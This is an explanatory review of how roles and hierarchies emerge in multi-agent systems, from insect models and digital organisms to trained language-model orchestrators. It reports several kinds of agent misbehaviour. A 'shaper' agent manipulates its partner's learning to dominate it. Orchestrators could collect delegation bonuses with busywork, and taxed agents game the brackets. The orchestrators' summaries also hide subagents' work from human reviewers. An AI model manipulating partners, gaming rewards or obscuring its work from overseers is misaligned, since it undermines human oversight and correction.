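Higher-ranked agents therefore get more reward and more control over contested resources, without any built-in difference in ability. This is behavioural specialization, since all six agents can choose either action and any of them could have ranked first. The ranks aren't castes, because only the agents' learned policies maintain them. The top agent gets its way when it and another agent want the same thing, but unlike some agents in language-model groups, it has no authority to assign work or give orders.

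To detect this inequality, a developer would have to record which agents yield to which others. Examining the agents before training, or testing each one's abilities afterwards, would not reveal it.

Rachum and colleagues think such hierarchies could benefit safety. They suggest that if groups of more capable agents had similar social dynamics, human operators would recognize how the groups make decisions and might find those decisions easier to interpret and correct. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Ram Rachum*, Rachum compares this with a team of people, who work more transparently than one person alone.

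Chicken Coop doesn't test this idea, and its results are partly evidence against the idea. A ranking is easy to read once measured, but it may be hard to correct. If a developer retrained the lowest agent to play hawk, the other five would still play hawk against it, and it would lose 10 points per round until it or they backed down. Replacing four of the six agents left most of the old ranking in place.

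### Can anyone predict or choose the winner?

Experiments from 2025 support the finding that identical learners end up in unequal pairs, including in richer settings. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. Both could have made a small detour, but the agent that first found the reward for reaching the far side learned to go straight, while the other stepped aside or waited. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't say how many times they repeated the training, so we know that this can happen but not how often.

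Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each with its own adapter, to play repeated rounds of Chicken. An agent that drove straight while its partner swerved earned 3 points, and the partner earned 1. If both swerved, they earned 2 each, and if neither did, they lost 5 each. All ten training runs ended with one agent driving straight and the other swerving. Each agent averaged 2 points across the runs, so each must have been the one driving straight in about half of them.

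A further test suggests that such an outcome may be both arbitrary and predictable. The researchers gave one agent a tally of the earlier results in each episode, and it won four of five runs. But the agents' habits already happened to favour it before training, when it drove straight and its partner swerved in 40% of first rounds. When the researchers changed the letters representing the partner's two actions, the opposite result became the most common at the start, and the better-informed agent lost all five runs. Someone who had measured the agents' habits before training could have guessed the winner, and a developer could have picked the winner by choosing different letters.

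*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) uses a simulation with hand-written rules instead of learning. In it, starting differences mainly affect how early a hierarchy forms. They matter less for how long it lasts, which depends on new variation in each generation.

An agent's starting position can also help predict whether it leads. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* describes three agents that learned to push a box past obstacles. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how strongly the others' actions responded to small changes in its position and speed, minus how strongly its actions responded to changes in theirs. The agent that started directly behind the box usually had the most influence while the team pushed straight ahead. In one of the three layouts, it led throughout the task with three of the six random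 seeds. With the other three, an agent at the side took over for the turn.

The researchers report a hierarchy in every case, but they count any difference in influence as a hierarchy, so they would almost always find one. Influence is also different from dominance. The agents shared the aim of moving the box, and an agent gave up nothing by following another's movements.

In Chicken, an agent can also take the top place by exploiting how its partner learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one agent, the "shaper", to maximize its total reward over five episodes, while its partner updated its policy after each episode. The shaper also saw a running tally of results across all five. It soon learned to swerve much less often, which taught the partner to give way. The shaper averaged 2.98 points per round and its partner 1.01, and the shaper won whether the partner initially tended to swerve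 or to drive straight.

These experiments used only pairs of agents and one small model, so they don't show whether a shaper could rise to the top of a larger group. If it could, chance would no longer determine the top rank, and the agent trained to manipulate the others' learning would be the most likely to hold it.

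## Castes and classes in evolved colonies and simulated economies

The ranks in Chicken Coop came only from learned habits, whereas a caste is a role for life. Biologists have studied how such roles develop in models of insect colonies and in evolving computer programs. In a related experiment, prompted by economists' questions about taxes, reinforcement learners with unequal skills formed something like social classes.

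### How a worker becomes a specialist

In 1996, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg published a simple model of how insects choose their work. Each task has a stimulus s, which grows while nobody does the task, as when unfed larvae signal hunger. Each worker has a threshold θ for that task and takes it up with probability

T = s² / (s² + θ²)

A worker whose threshold equals the stimulus responds half the time. Now suppose that s = 5, worker A has a threshold of 2 and worker B has a threshold of 10:

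- A responds with probability 25 / (25 + 4) = 0.86
- B responds with probability 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20

A's work then reduces the demand, which widens the gap. At s = 2, A still responds half the time, but B responds only 4% of the time. If A dies and the demand climbs to 20, B responds 80% of the time. B rarely feeds larvae because A usually keeps the demand low, so this colony has a division of labour but no castes.

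The 1996 model doesn't explain where the different thresholds come from. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg let thresholds change with experience. Doing a task lowers a worker's threshold for it, and not doing it raises the threshold.

This locks in small differences, even ones that begin by luck. Suppose workers A and B both start with a threshold of 5, the demand stays at 5, and thresholds move by 1 each round. Each worker has a 50% chance of responding. If A happens to do the task and B doesn't, their thresholds become 4 and 6, and their chances of responding become 61% and 41%. If the same thing happens in the next two rounds, the thresholds reach 2 and 8, and the chances reach 86% and 28%.

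Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five identical workers with two tasks. Each worker's threshold for each task started at 500, fell by 10 for each unit of time spent on that task, and rose by 1 for each unit spent away from it. A worker therefore became more responsive to a task only if it spent more than about 9% of its time on it. Three workers came to specialize in one task and two in the other. Both tasks needed the same total amount of work, so the three spent about 55% of their time on their task and the two about 80%.

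The model also predicts when such a role will outlast the situation that produced it. In a colony of 100 workers, the researchers removed the 50 specialists in one task and returned them later. The remaining workers began to take over the task only if the absence exceeded 1,700 time units, and they tended to keep it after the specialists returned only if the absence exceeded 3,700. By then, the replacements had become strongly attached to the task and the old specialists had lost their readiness to do it.

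This is a prediction about insects, and real colonies are more complicated. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* that the model needs other factors. Skill may be one of them. In the simulations of *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, workers got better at a task with practice and then switched less. But specialists emerged even when experience had little influence on the choice of task, because once the workers had spread over the tasks in the right proportions, they had little reason to switch.

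### Making it costly to change jobs

An insect can lose time when it changes tasks. A forager honeybee that becomes a nurse has to move to another part of the hive, and its glands have to change before it can feed the brood. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* reports delays in ants. Biologists can't easily vary these delays in a living colony, so Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, varied them in colonies of digital organisms.

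Each organism was a short computer program that could copy itself, perform calculations and send messages to its neighbours. The programs evolved instead of learning by reinforcement, so they didn't improve with experience during an organism's life. Random mutations occurred when a whole group reproduced, and groups that reproduced faster replaced others.

Goldsby (2011) describes the design in detail in her thesis, *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*. All members of a group had the same program. They could earn resources by performing nine logic tasks, and a group reproduced after collecting 500 units. Each time an organism did a task, it received at most 5% of that task's remaining resource, so groups did best when they performed several types of task. A group could do this with generalists that each did every task once, or with specialists that each repeated a different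 task.

Goldsby then made organisms lose 0, 25 or 50 processing cycles whenever they changed tasks, and ran 50 trials at each penalty. She measured division of labour by mutual information, which is how much knowing the organism helps predict its task. It is 0 when all members have the same mix of tasks. With base-2 logarithms, it equals the JSD for two equally active agents, but it can exceed 1 in larger groups.

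She also varied the amount of resources a group needed:

| Units needed to reproduce | No switching cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

In the 500-unit groups, division of labour more than doubled between the lowest and highest costs. The groups performed five or six types of task at every cost, so the increase came from individuals specialising more narrowly.

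Switching costs mattered much less when groups needed 1,000 units. The environment started with only 900, so these groups had to wait for more resources to flow in. They did better if they collected all types at once, which gave them a reason to divide the work even when switching was free.

Without any such pressure, a colony can balance its work without specialists. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* describes simulated colonies whose workers had evolved neural networks. The colonies did best when they did three times as much work on one task as on the other. When switching tasks was free, they reached this ratio, which each worker could help achieve by splitting its own time three to one. In 19 of 20 of these simulations, workers switched tasks more often than chance would produce.

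### Same program, different jobs

Goldsby's organisms could specialize even though they all had the same program, because the program could respond to local information. In one environment, the tasks consisted of choosing different role numbers, and a successful group evolved the rule

role number = column + 5 × row

On a five-by-five grid, an organism in column 3 and row 2 would therefore take role 13. This is similar to giving each agent that shares a neural network its own identifying number, except that here the rule evolved.

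To check which information the groups used, Goldsby disabled parts of their programs. In the role-number environment, removing the ability to sense location reduced the median division of labour from 2.39 to 0, but removing messages did not reduce it. The reverse was true of the groups that performed logic tasks, which relied on messages.

Some of those messages contained results. In one group, a young organism sent its parent the answer to a simple logic task, and the parent used it to solve two harder ones. When Goldsby gave each organism different input numbers, so that a neighbour's answer was no longer useful, the group could not perform any tasks.

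Goldsby and colleagues report that under high switching costs, organisms often lost the ability to do tasks alone. According to the university's account, *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life* (2012), isolated organisms could no longer copy themselves. The organisms had evolved programs that relied on input from others. This was a more serious failure than that of the cooks in Forced Coordination, who could not succeed alone because of the layout.

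Although the organisms depended on one another, none had a skill the others lacked. They all had the same program, so any of them might have done another's job if it had been in the same position and received the same messages.

### Dirty work

A later experiment produced something much closer to a caste. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested an explanation for why most cells in an animal's body don't produce offspring, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*. Energy production can damage DNA, so an organism may benefit if some cells produce energy while others keep an undamaged copy of the genes.

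The researchers simulated a world of 400 digital "multicells", each with up to 25 cells, and ran 30 trials for each level of damage. A multicell collected resources when its cells performed logic functions. Once a multicell had enough resources, the computer randomly chose one eligible cell to found a new multicell.

One of the nine functions was harmless. Each time a cell used any of the others, every instruction in its program had the same small chance of being altered. The programs could also evolve to use an instruction that made a cell ineligible to found a multicell, and all of that cell's daughters inherited this status.

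The share of cells that gave up reproduction depended on how harmful the work was. When it did little damage, few cells stopped reproducing. When each use of a damaging function had a 0.00075 probability of changing any given instruction, an average of 71.6% of cells stopped, and they did 99% of the damaging work. A non-reproducing cell used damaging functions about 64 times, compared with 0.6 times for a reproducing cell. After 64 uses, about 5% of a cell's instructions would have changed. At a hundred times that damage level, a single use would change 7.5%, so the work was too destructive to be worth doing, and non-reproducing cells became less common again.

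This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that hazardous work can be concentrated among some members of a group. But the work was hazardous only to the workers themselves, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that tasks that endanger other people will fall to one AI agent.

The caste formed in two stages. First, some cells did more of the damaging work than others while all could still reproduce. Later, the hard-working cells became unable to reproduce. In all 30 trials, Goldsby and colleagues found that the workload became uneven before non-reproducing cells appeared. To test whether this first stage mattered, they changed the rules so that each time a cell did damaging work, the damage went to whichever eligible cell had the least so far. With the damage spread evenly, only 6.4% of cells became unable to reproduce. Temporary specialization had evidently helped the permanent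 role evolve.

The cells' different roles also let populations do new work. When the researchers made some functions much more damaging than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved non-reproducing workers, and 24 of those 27 came to use the most damaging function. When cells could not give up reproduction, only 3 of 30 populations came to use it. But late in life, multicells from the populations that evolved workers typically gathered resources at 18% of their earlier rate, compared with 40% for multicells that could not have workers.

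When the researchers removed the blocking instruction from some worker cells, those cells could reproduce again and initially spread. They later died out because they passed damaged programs on to new multicells. Competition between multicells therefore kept the caste in place, even though individual cells could have more descendants for a while by leaving it.

The experimenters supplied the instruction that made a cell permanently unable to found a multicell, so the results show when evolution will use such a mechanism but not how it might arise. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* (Gao, Park and colleagues, 2021) examines when evolution favors cells that stay non-reproductive over cells that can switch back. In its model, this requires, among other conditions, that changing cell type carries a penalty and that non-reproductive cells help the organism a lot.

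Dangerous work doesn't always produce a caste. In another of Goldsby's experiments, organisms risked death each time they did certain tasks. They evolved to do the safer tasks first and the riskier ones later. In one group, each organism did the safe task and reproduced, did both again, and then repeated the risky task until it died. Every organism eventually took on the risky task, so it belonged to a stage of life rather than to particular individuals. This pattern was clear with two tasks, but some of the three-task results were not statistically significant.

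### Builders and gatherers

Unlike these simulations, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning. It trained agents in a small economy to study taxes. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them for coins, and built houses from one unit of wood and one of stone. Each agent received between 10 and 30 coins for a house, depending on its fixed building skill. An agent's reward increased with its coins, though each extra coin added less, and decreased with the effort it spent.

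Agents with low skill became gatherers and sold materials, while those with high skill bought materials and built. Both could gain from this trade. For example, a gatherer who would earn 10 coins from building a house could instead sell the wood and stone for 7 coins each, or 14 in total. A buyer who earns 30 coins from the house would keep 16 after paying for the materials. In the illustrated four-agent game, one highly skilled agent became the builder, did the most work and earned the most.

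All the agents shared one neural network, but they could still take on different roles because the network received each agent's skill as part of its input. Stable roles evidently don't always require private adapters, which Mao and Perrault needed in Cleanup.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the roles entirely to unequal skill, but in this version of the game they also assigned starting places by skill. The least skilled agents began near wood, the next near stone, and the most skilled in an area with neither. These starting places could have encouraged the same division between gathering and building. Swapping the agents' places while keeping their skills would help separate the two causes.

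Because the designer sets both, someone who knows the setup can predict the builders much more accurately than the winner in Chicken Coop. The roles are less fixed than castes, however, since a gatherer can still build a house but earns less from it. "Class" is a better word for such a group, whose members do similar work and have similar incomes but can do other work.

### Taxing one role affects the others

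A separate neural network, the planner, set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year. At the end of the year, the game collected the taxes and shared the revenue equally among the agents. The planner also learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the agents' welfare. Its inputs included the agents' incomes but not their skills.

The agents produced the most without taxes, but their wealth was the least equal. In the four-agent game, the learned tax policy raised the product of equality and productivity by 12% over a standard formula from tax theory. Low-skilled agents earned 9% more from trade under the learned policy than under the other tax systems, and taxes moved 46% more wealth from the top builder to the others.

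But a tax on the builder could also hurt the gatherers. Only the builder, the most skilled agent, earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the planner raised that bracket's tax rate, the builder bought fewer materials, their price fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A designer who changes the reward for one role therefore has to consider the other agents that depend on it.

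The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. The planner had learned to charge high rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower ones just above that. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate is 50% in that range and zero elsewhere. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 111 coins in total. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 60.5. The agents didn't do this under a tax schedule based on US federal rates, which rise with income.

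Taxes gave the designer some control over how much agents traded and earned, but the agents found their own ways to respond. The building skills that encouraged the roles stayed fixed throughout each game. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) extends this economy by letting agents trade skills, so a low-skilled agent may not have to remain a gatherer.

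### What could fix a role in trained agents

The experiments suggest four sources of lasting roles. Their counterparts in trained neural agents are:

| Source | Example | Counterpart in trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement | Insects respond more readily to tasks they have done | Training makes rewarded choices more likely |
| Switching costs | Digital organisms lose time when they change tasks | Agents lose time moving between jobs |
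| Inherited difference | Daughters of worker cells cannot found multicells | Agents start with different weights, or developers copy a trained specialist |
| Unequal skill | Builders receive different amounts for a house | Agents have different models, tools or permissions |

Self-reinforcement has the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning, but the processes differ. In the insect model, doing a task lowers the threshold even if the work was useless. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen a choice only if the result was better than expected, so a trained agent can abandon a job that stops being rewarded, provided training continues. If developers freeze its weights, the agent can't forget its old role the way the removed insects did, though it may still behave differently when its situation changes.

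Trained agents, like insects, can lose time when they switch tasks. A cook, for example, may have to cross the kitchen between jobs. Designers could shorten this delay by moving the workstations closer together. But Goldsby's colonies evolved over many generations, so we can't infer from them how strongly a given delay would affect a reinforcement learner.

The analogy between evolved colonies and trained agents is weakest on inheritance. Selection can produce inherited differences even when all individuals face the same task. *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences* (Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring, 2015) models a group that needs the right mix of two subtasks, so individuals suited to the rarer one have an advantage. Reinforcement learners can also benefit from doing a neglected job, but they learn the difference during training and don't pass it to offspring. A developer can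 carry a role into a new team by copying an agent's weights, though the copy may not behave the same way there.

The dirty-work result has no ordinary counterpart. Using a trained network doesn't normally damage its weights, and developers can save a backup, so a team doesn't need to keep one member idle to protect a clean copy.

The finding about unequal skill applies directly to trained AI agents, because Zheng and colleagues' agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Unequal skill can also produce a monopoly if a developer gives only one agent a necessary tool. The other agents cannot take over that agent's role through practice alone, but unlike a worker cell's daughters, they can take it over once they have access to the tool and know how to use it.

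## Orchestrators and workers in jointly trained language-model teams

In many language-model teams, the agents start with different tools. One agent, the orchestrator, can create other agents, called subagents, and assign them work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, uses reinforcement learning to teach its orchestrator when to use subagents and what to ask of them. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train such teams, calls this the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

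### Training one agent and freezing the rest

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the first model it trained this way, describes a team in which every agent can search the web and read pages. The orchestrator has two more tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a written role description, and the other gives that subagent a task. Each subagent works with its own message history and sends back a single message when it finishes. Several subagents can work at once.

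Training changes only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. To save computation, Moonshot began with small models as subagents and later switched to larger ones.

Freezing the subagents makes it easier to assign credit. Suppose ten subagents each look up one company's revenue. Nine find the right figure, the tenth misreads a table, and the final answer is wrong. If all ten learned from the team's reward, training would discourage the nine good searches along with the bad one. The same problem gave the idle agent in Cleanup full credit for its team's best games. When the subagents are frozen, their messages are part of the orchestrator's environment, like search results. The orchestrator can still get a low reward for a good plan that a subagent carried out badly, but it faces the same subagents in every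 attempt, so these errors should average out.

The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to specialize. If the orchestrator creates a "patent researcher" and a "fact checker" from the same checkpoint, they differ only in their instructions and message histories.

### Why an orchestrator may not delegate

An orchestrator early in training is probably bad at dividing work. It may leave out part of the question or give a subagent too little information, and then it does worse than if it had answered alone. Reinforcement learning would then make it delegate less often, before it has learned to do it well. Moonshot calls this failure serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, like the one that kept Overcooked cooks in narrow jobs.

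To prevent it, Moonshot adds two bonuses to the reward:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term, r(parallel), rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Used alone, it would lead the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The middle term, r(finish), therefore rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term scores the final answer. Both λs shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final answer is rewarded.

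Moonshot's account of the reward doesn't give the values of the λs or the exact formulas for the bonuses. For illustration, suppose that both λs start at 0.2, that r(parallel) is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates any subagents, and that a right answer is worth 1:

| What the orchestrator does | Early reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 1.0 | 1 |
| Four useful subagents, all finish, right answer | 1.4 | 1 |
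| Twenty subagents with impossible subtasks, none finish, wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Twenty subagents with trivial subtasks, all finish, wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, successful delegation earns the most reward, so the orchestrator has a reason to practise it. But the fourth row shows that an orchestrator that can't answer a question could still collect both bonuses by handing out busywork, because the finishing bonus discourages impossible subtasks but not trivial ones. This is presumably one reason the bonuses have to fade.

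Once they have faded, the cases in the first two rows earn the same reward. Something else then has to make delegation worthwhile, and in Moonshot's design it is a time limit.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

Moonshot limits each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when several agents act at once. A stage begins when the orchestrator takes an action, which may launch a group of subagents, and ends when the slowest of them finishes. The total over all stages t is

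critical steps = Σ [orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t]

Suppose a question requires 60 search steps. The orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents and, after they finish, one more to write the answer. If the subagents need 10, 12 and 38 steps, the critical steps are (1 + 38) + 1 = 40. If the orchestrator instead divides the work evenly, at 20 steps each, the critical steps fall to (1 + 20) + 1 = 22, although the agents still take 62 steps in total.

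With a limit of 30 critical steps, only the even split would succeed. Handing the whole search to one subagent would take (1 + 60) + 1 = 62 critical steps, which is no faster than working alone. The limit therefore rewards an orchestrator only when it divides the work well.

However, the limit does little to discourage useless subagents. If the orchestrator adds twenty that take five steps each, the total rises from 62 steps to 162, but the critical steps stay at 22. The extra subagents would raise the critical steps only if one of them were the slowest. The added computation still costs money. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a guide for users, warns that a task costs several times as much with a swarm, Moonshot's name for such a team, as with one agent.

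Moonshot's training tasks also encouraged parallel work. They were synthetic tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as checking many independent sources or reading a large set of documents. The tasks didn't tell the model to work in parallel, but its accuracy and its use of parallel subagents both rose during training.

### How much the swarm gained

Moonshot compared one K2.5 agent with a K2.5 swarm on three benchmarks:

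| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

In *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm's largest gain over a single agent was 17.8 points, on BrowseComp. Much of that gain may come from extra room to work in, and not from any division of labour. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a long search can fill that space. Subagents have more room between them because each has its own message history. When Moonshot instead let the single agent discard its history each time the space filled up and carry on, its score rose by 14.3 points, to 74.9.

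The swarm could also do more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each subagent it created had up to 100. Moonshot also designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work, so a gain there is unsurprising.

None of the three comparisons includes an orchestrator with the same tools but no training in how to use them, so we can't tell how much of the trained swarm's advantage over a single agent came from the training. An ablation that removed one bonus at a time would also help, because the case for each bonus currently rests only on a plausible account of what would go wrong without it.

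The evidence for speed is clearer. On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long the swarm and the single agent took to reach a given score. The swarm was 3 times as fast at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. Moonshot describes the swarm's time as nearly constant, but by its figures that time rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 units over that range, while the single agent's rose from about 1.8 to over 7.

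The programming teams that Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested gained much less, probably in large part because pieces of a program depend on each other more than searches for separate facts do. The swarm's speed-up is still small for a system that can use up to 100 subagents. Amdahl's law suggests this is because the orchestrator has to plan the search before the subagents start, wait for the slowest one to finish, and then combine the results.

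### From 100 subagents to 300

Moonshot AI's January 2026 launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. Kimi K2.6, released in April, raised this to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, the product now runs on Kimi K3, still with up to 300 subagents. Both of Moonshot's guides to the swarm report BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for a swarm. Neither guide explains the test conditions, and the scores don't match those in the technical report. The gain of 17.4 points is almost the same, but the single-agent score is far lower.

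More subagents don't necessarily mean more roles. In one of Moonshot's examples, the user wants the three leading creators in each of 100 YouTube categories, and the swarm creates 300 subagents to search for them. They all do the same kind of work on different categories. If we sorted their actions into types such as "search" and "read a page", the JSD would be close to 0, which makes this a generalist team by Mieczkowski and colleagues' definition. In another example, the swarm reviews a product launch plan, with one subagent acting as a product manager, one as a sceptical investor and one as the head of customer success. These roles do differ, but only in the instructions the orchestrator gave each subagent.

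A stronger model may also have less need of a swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for the July model, reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2. The model can take in a million tokens, so it can also run with no special handling of long histories, and it then scores 90.4. K2.5 reached only 78.4 with a swarm. The post gives no separate score for a K3 swarm, but it describes one in which more than 20 subagents at a time helped to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. As single agents get better at long searches, speed may become the main reason to divide the work.

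### Training the workers as well

Moonshot trains the orchestrator and freezes the subagents, while other developers do the reverse. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a move in 2025 towards training subagents that serve a frozen main model. For example, a search subagent may receive a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly using the documents the subagent found, and 0 if not. The skill builds up in the subagent's weights, so this method produces capability specialization, which Moonshot's can't. The survey also covers subagents trained to plan for the main model or decide how much computation it should use. Such subagents may control the model they nominally serve.

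Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained several copies of one model to improve together without an orchestrator. The copies first answer a maths question separately. They then see what the others wrote, revise their answers over further rounds, and settle the result by majority vote. The vote takes the place of a correct answer in the training data:

- A generator, which writes a first answer, trains on those of its own first answers that agree with the vote.
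- A critic, which revises answers, trains on its own revisions that ended in agreement with the vote, including some that began with a wrong answer.

Because each copy learns only from its own output, small differences between the copies can persist and grow, much as they did with private adapters in Cleanup. Over five rounds of training, the team's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with the small model Phi-3, and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral 7B. A single model that trained on its own answers stopped improving after about one round. The team also did worse when the researchers left out the critics.

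The designers assigned the generator and critic roles, but the variety among copies with the same job emerged. That variety is useful because copies that make different mistakes can correct each other, but it isn't a division of labour. Training on the majority vote is also risky, because if most of the copies share a mistake, they will all train on it.

*Heterogeneous Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose even the structure of the team. The algorithm starts with a pool of different language models and alternates between two steps. In the role step, it searches for a good network, meaning a plan of which model passes its output to which. It tries many random networks, scores each on the task, and moves the candidates towards those that scored best. In the weight step, it keeps the best network and adjusts the models' weights.

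The weight step requires an estimate of how much each model contributes. The algorithm assigns models to places in the network at random several times, allowing repeats. Each model's score is the average score of its teams, weighted by how many places it filled in each. For example, a model that fills two places in a team that scores 60 and one place in a team that scores 75 gets (2 × 60 + 75) / 3 = 65. This method addresses the problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing its subagents, but only roughly, because a mediocre model that lands in strong teams by chance gets credit for their scores.

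Feng and colleagues report that their method beat 15 alternatives by an average of 18.5% across 12 tasks, and that it benefited from a diverse pool of models. In this method, a role is a position in a network that stays fixed once the search ends. No agent assigns work, but the model in the last position has more influence than the others because it writes the final answer.

### When one of two agents stops contributing

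Training both members of a team can also leave one of them with little to do. In the teams that Zhiwei Zhang, Xiaomin Li and colleagues (2025) studied in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, a planning agent, which proposes the next step and monitors progress, takes turns with a reasoning agent, which carries out the step. After reinforcement learning, one agent often did nearly all the thinking, so the pair was in effect a single agent.

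They traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided each conversation's effect on the weights by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations both end in the right answer and have the same advantage, but one takes 2 turns and the other 10. Each turn in the short conversation gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn in the long one gets 1/10. Training therefore strengthens each choice that led to the quick finish five times as much. An agent can finish quickly by skipping the exchange with its partner.

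The researchers removed this division and added a reward for influence. To estimate a turn's influence, they compared how likely the next turn was with and without it. If removing the planner's message barely changed what the reasoning agent wrote next, the message had little influence. They averaged this measure over similar messages because a measurement from one conversation would be noisy. With more exchange, the reasoning agent can get stuck on its earlier mistakes, so they also trained it to discard what it had written and start again when doing so made the right answer more likely. The full method reduced idleness and improved results.

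A planner could earn a high reward for influence by giving confident but wrong advice that its partner follows. The researchers also keep the reward for a correct answer, which should limit this.

This idle agent resembles Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agent but has a different cause, an accounting rule that favored short conversations. Serial collapse produces much the same result for a third reason. Moonshot's help page describes it as the orchestrator handing everything to one subagent, which differs slightly from the technical report's description. A developer who finds that one agent in a team does all the work can't tell from that alone what went wrong.

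### What the orchestrator controls

In a K2.5 swarm, the orchestrator decides whether to create a team, how large it should be, what each subagent is for and what the final answer says. Orchestrators in other systems make more of the decisions. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well language models orchestrate, defines a swarm as a system in which the orchestrator also chooses each subagent's underlying model and tools. Such an orchestrator controls what its subagents are able to do as well as what they are told to do.

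The orchestrator is also the only agent with an overall view. K2.5's subagents keep separate histories and send back their conclusions without a record of how they reached them. Moonshot presents this as an advantage because it keeps the orchestrator from being overloaded with detail. But a subagent that sees only one part of a job may have no way to detect that the whole is harmful or mistaken, and the orchestrator can't see a subagent's error if the summary reads well.

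A few decisions therefore direct a great deal of work. Moonshot's guide to K2.6 mentions parallel workflows of up to 4,000 steps, of which the orchestrator takes 15. A person could read all 15, but reading the rest would be impractical. They would learn what the orchestrator had asked for but not what the subagents did to get it.

An orchestrator's mistakes can also spread further than a single agent's. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request, and advises developers to set explicit limits. If an orchestrator with this tendency misreads a request, it may repeat the error in its instructions to every subagent it creates.

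Ability is spread much more evenly across the team than control. Moonshot describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, like the orchestrator. A single K2.5 agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, so one agent would probably have been enough for most of the questions that the swarm could answer. A subagent could probably lead a team itself if a developer gave it the two extra tools. Putting a subagent in the orchestrator's place would test whether training gave the orchestrator an ability that the frozen checkpoints lack, such as judging when a task is worth dividing.

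The orchestrator's position depends on its permissions, which a designer can arrange differently. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research team whose orchestrator has control but little capability. It can create tasks, read and write on a shared message board, and prepare a report, but it has no browsing tools of its own. It also starts without the tool that sends the report to the user, which the surrounding software, known as the harness, unlocks later in the process.

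### What training produced and what the designers set

The designers fixed most of the swarm's structure before training began: there would be one orchestrator, only it could create subagents, and subagents would report to it. Within that structure, the swarm has dozens of job titles, and Moonshot writes that a varied group of agents "emerges organically" from the orchestrator's decisions. The design also determines which agent is in charge, whereas luck determined the top agent in Chicken Coop.

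The subagents' roles aren't emergent in the strict sense either, because another agent assigns them, as in Zarov and colleagues' teams. They last only as long as the orchestrator keeps using them. Roles are even more temporary in *ArcticSwarm*, where the harness changes an agent's instructions and tools with each assignment. An agent that has finished browsing returns to the pool and reviews other agents' work the next time it is idle.

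Moonshot's training produced the orchestrator's judgement about when and how to delegate, but even this is hard to isolate from outside. In one showcase, K2.5 turned 24 hours of video-game footage into a web page. It created 32 subagents to analyse one video each, read their results, and then created nine more to cut clips. In its written reasoning, the orchestrator cites an instruction file with a direction to use parallel subagents for large videos. At least the first 32 therefore followed from an instruction, although the delegation looks like a learned decision.

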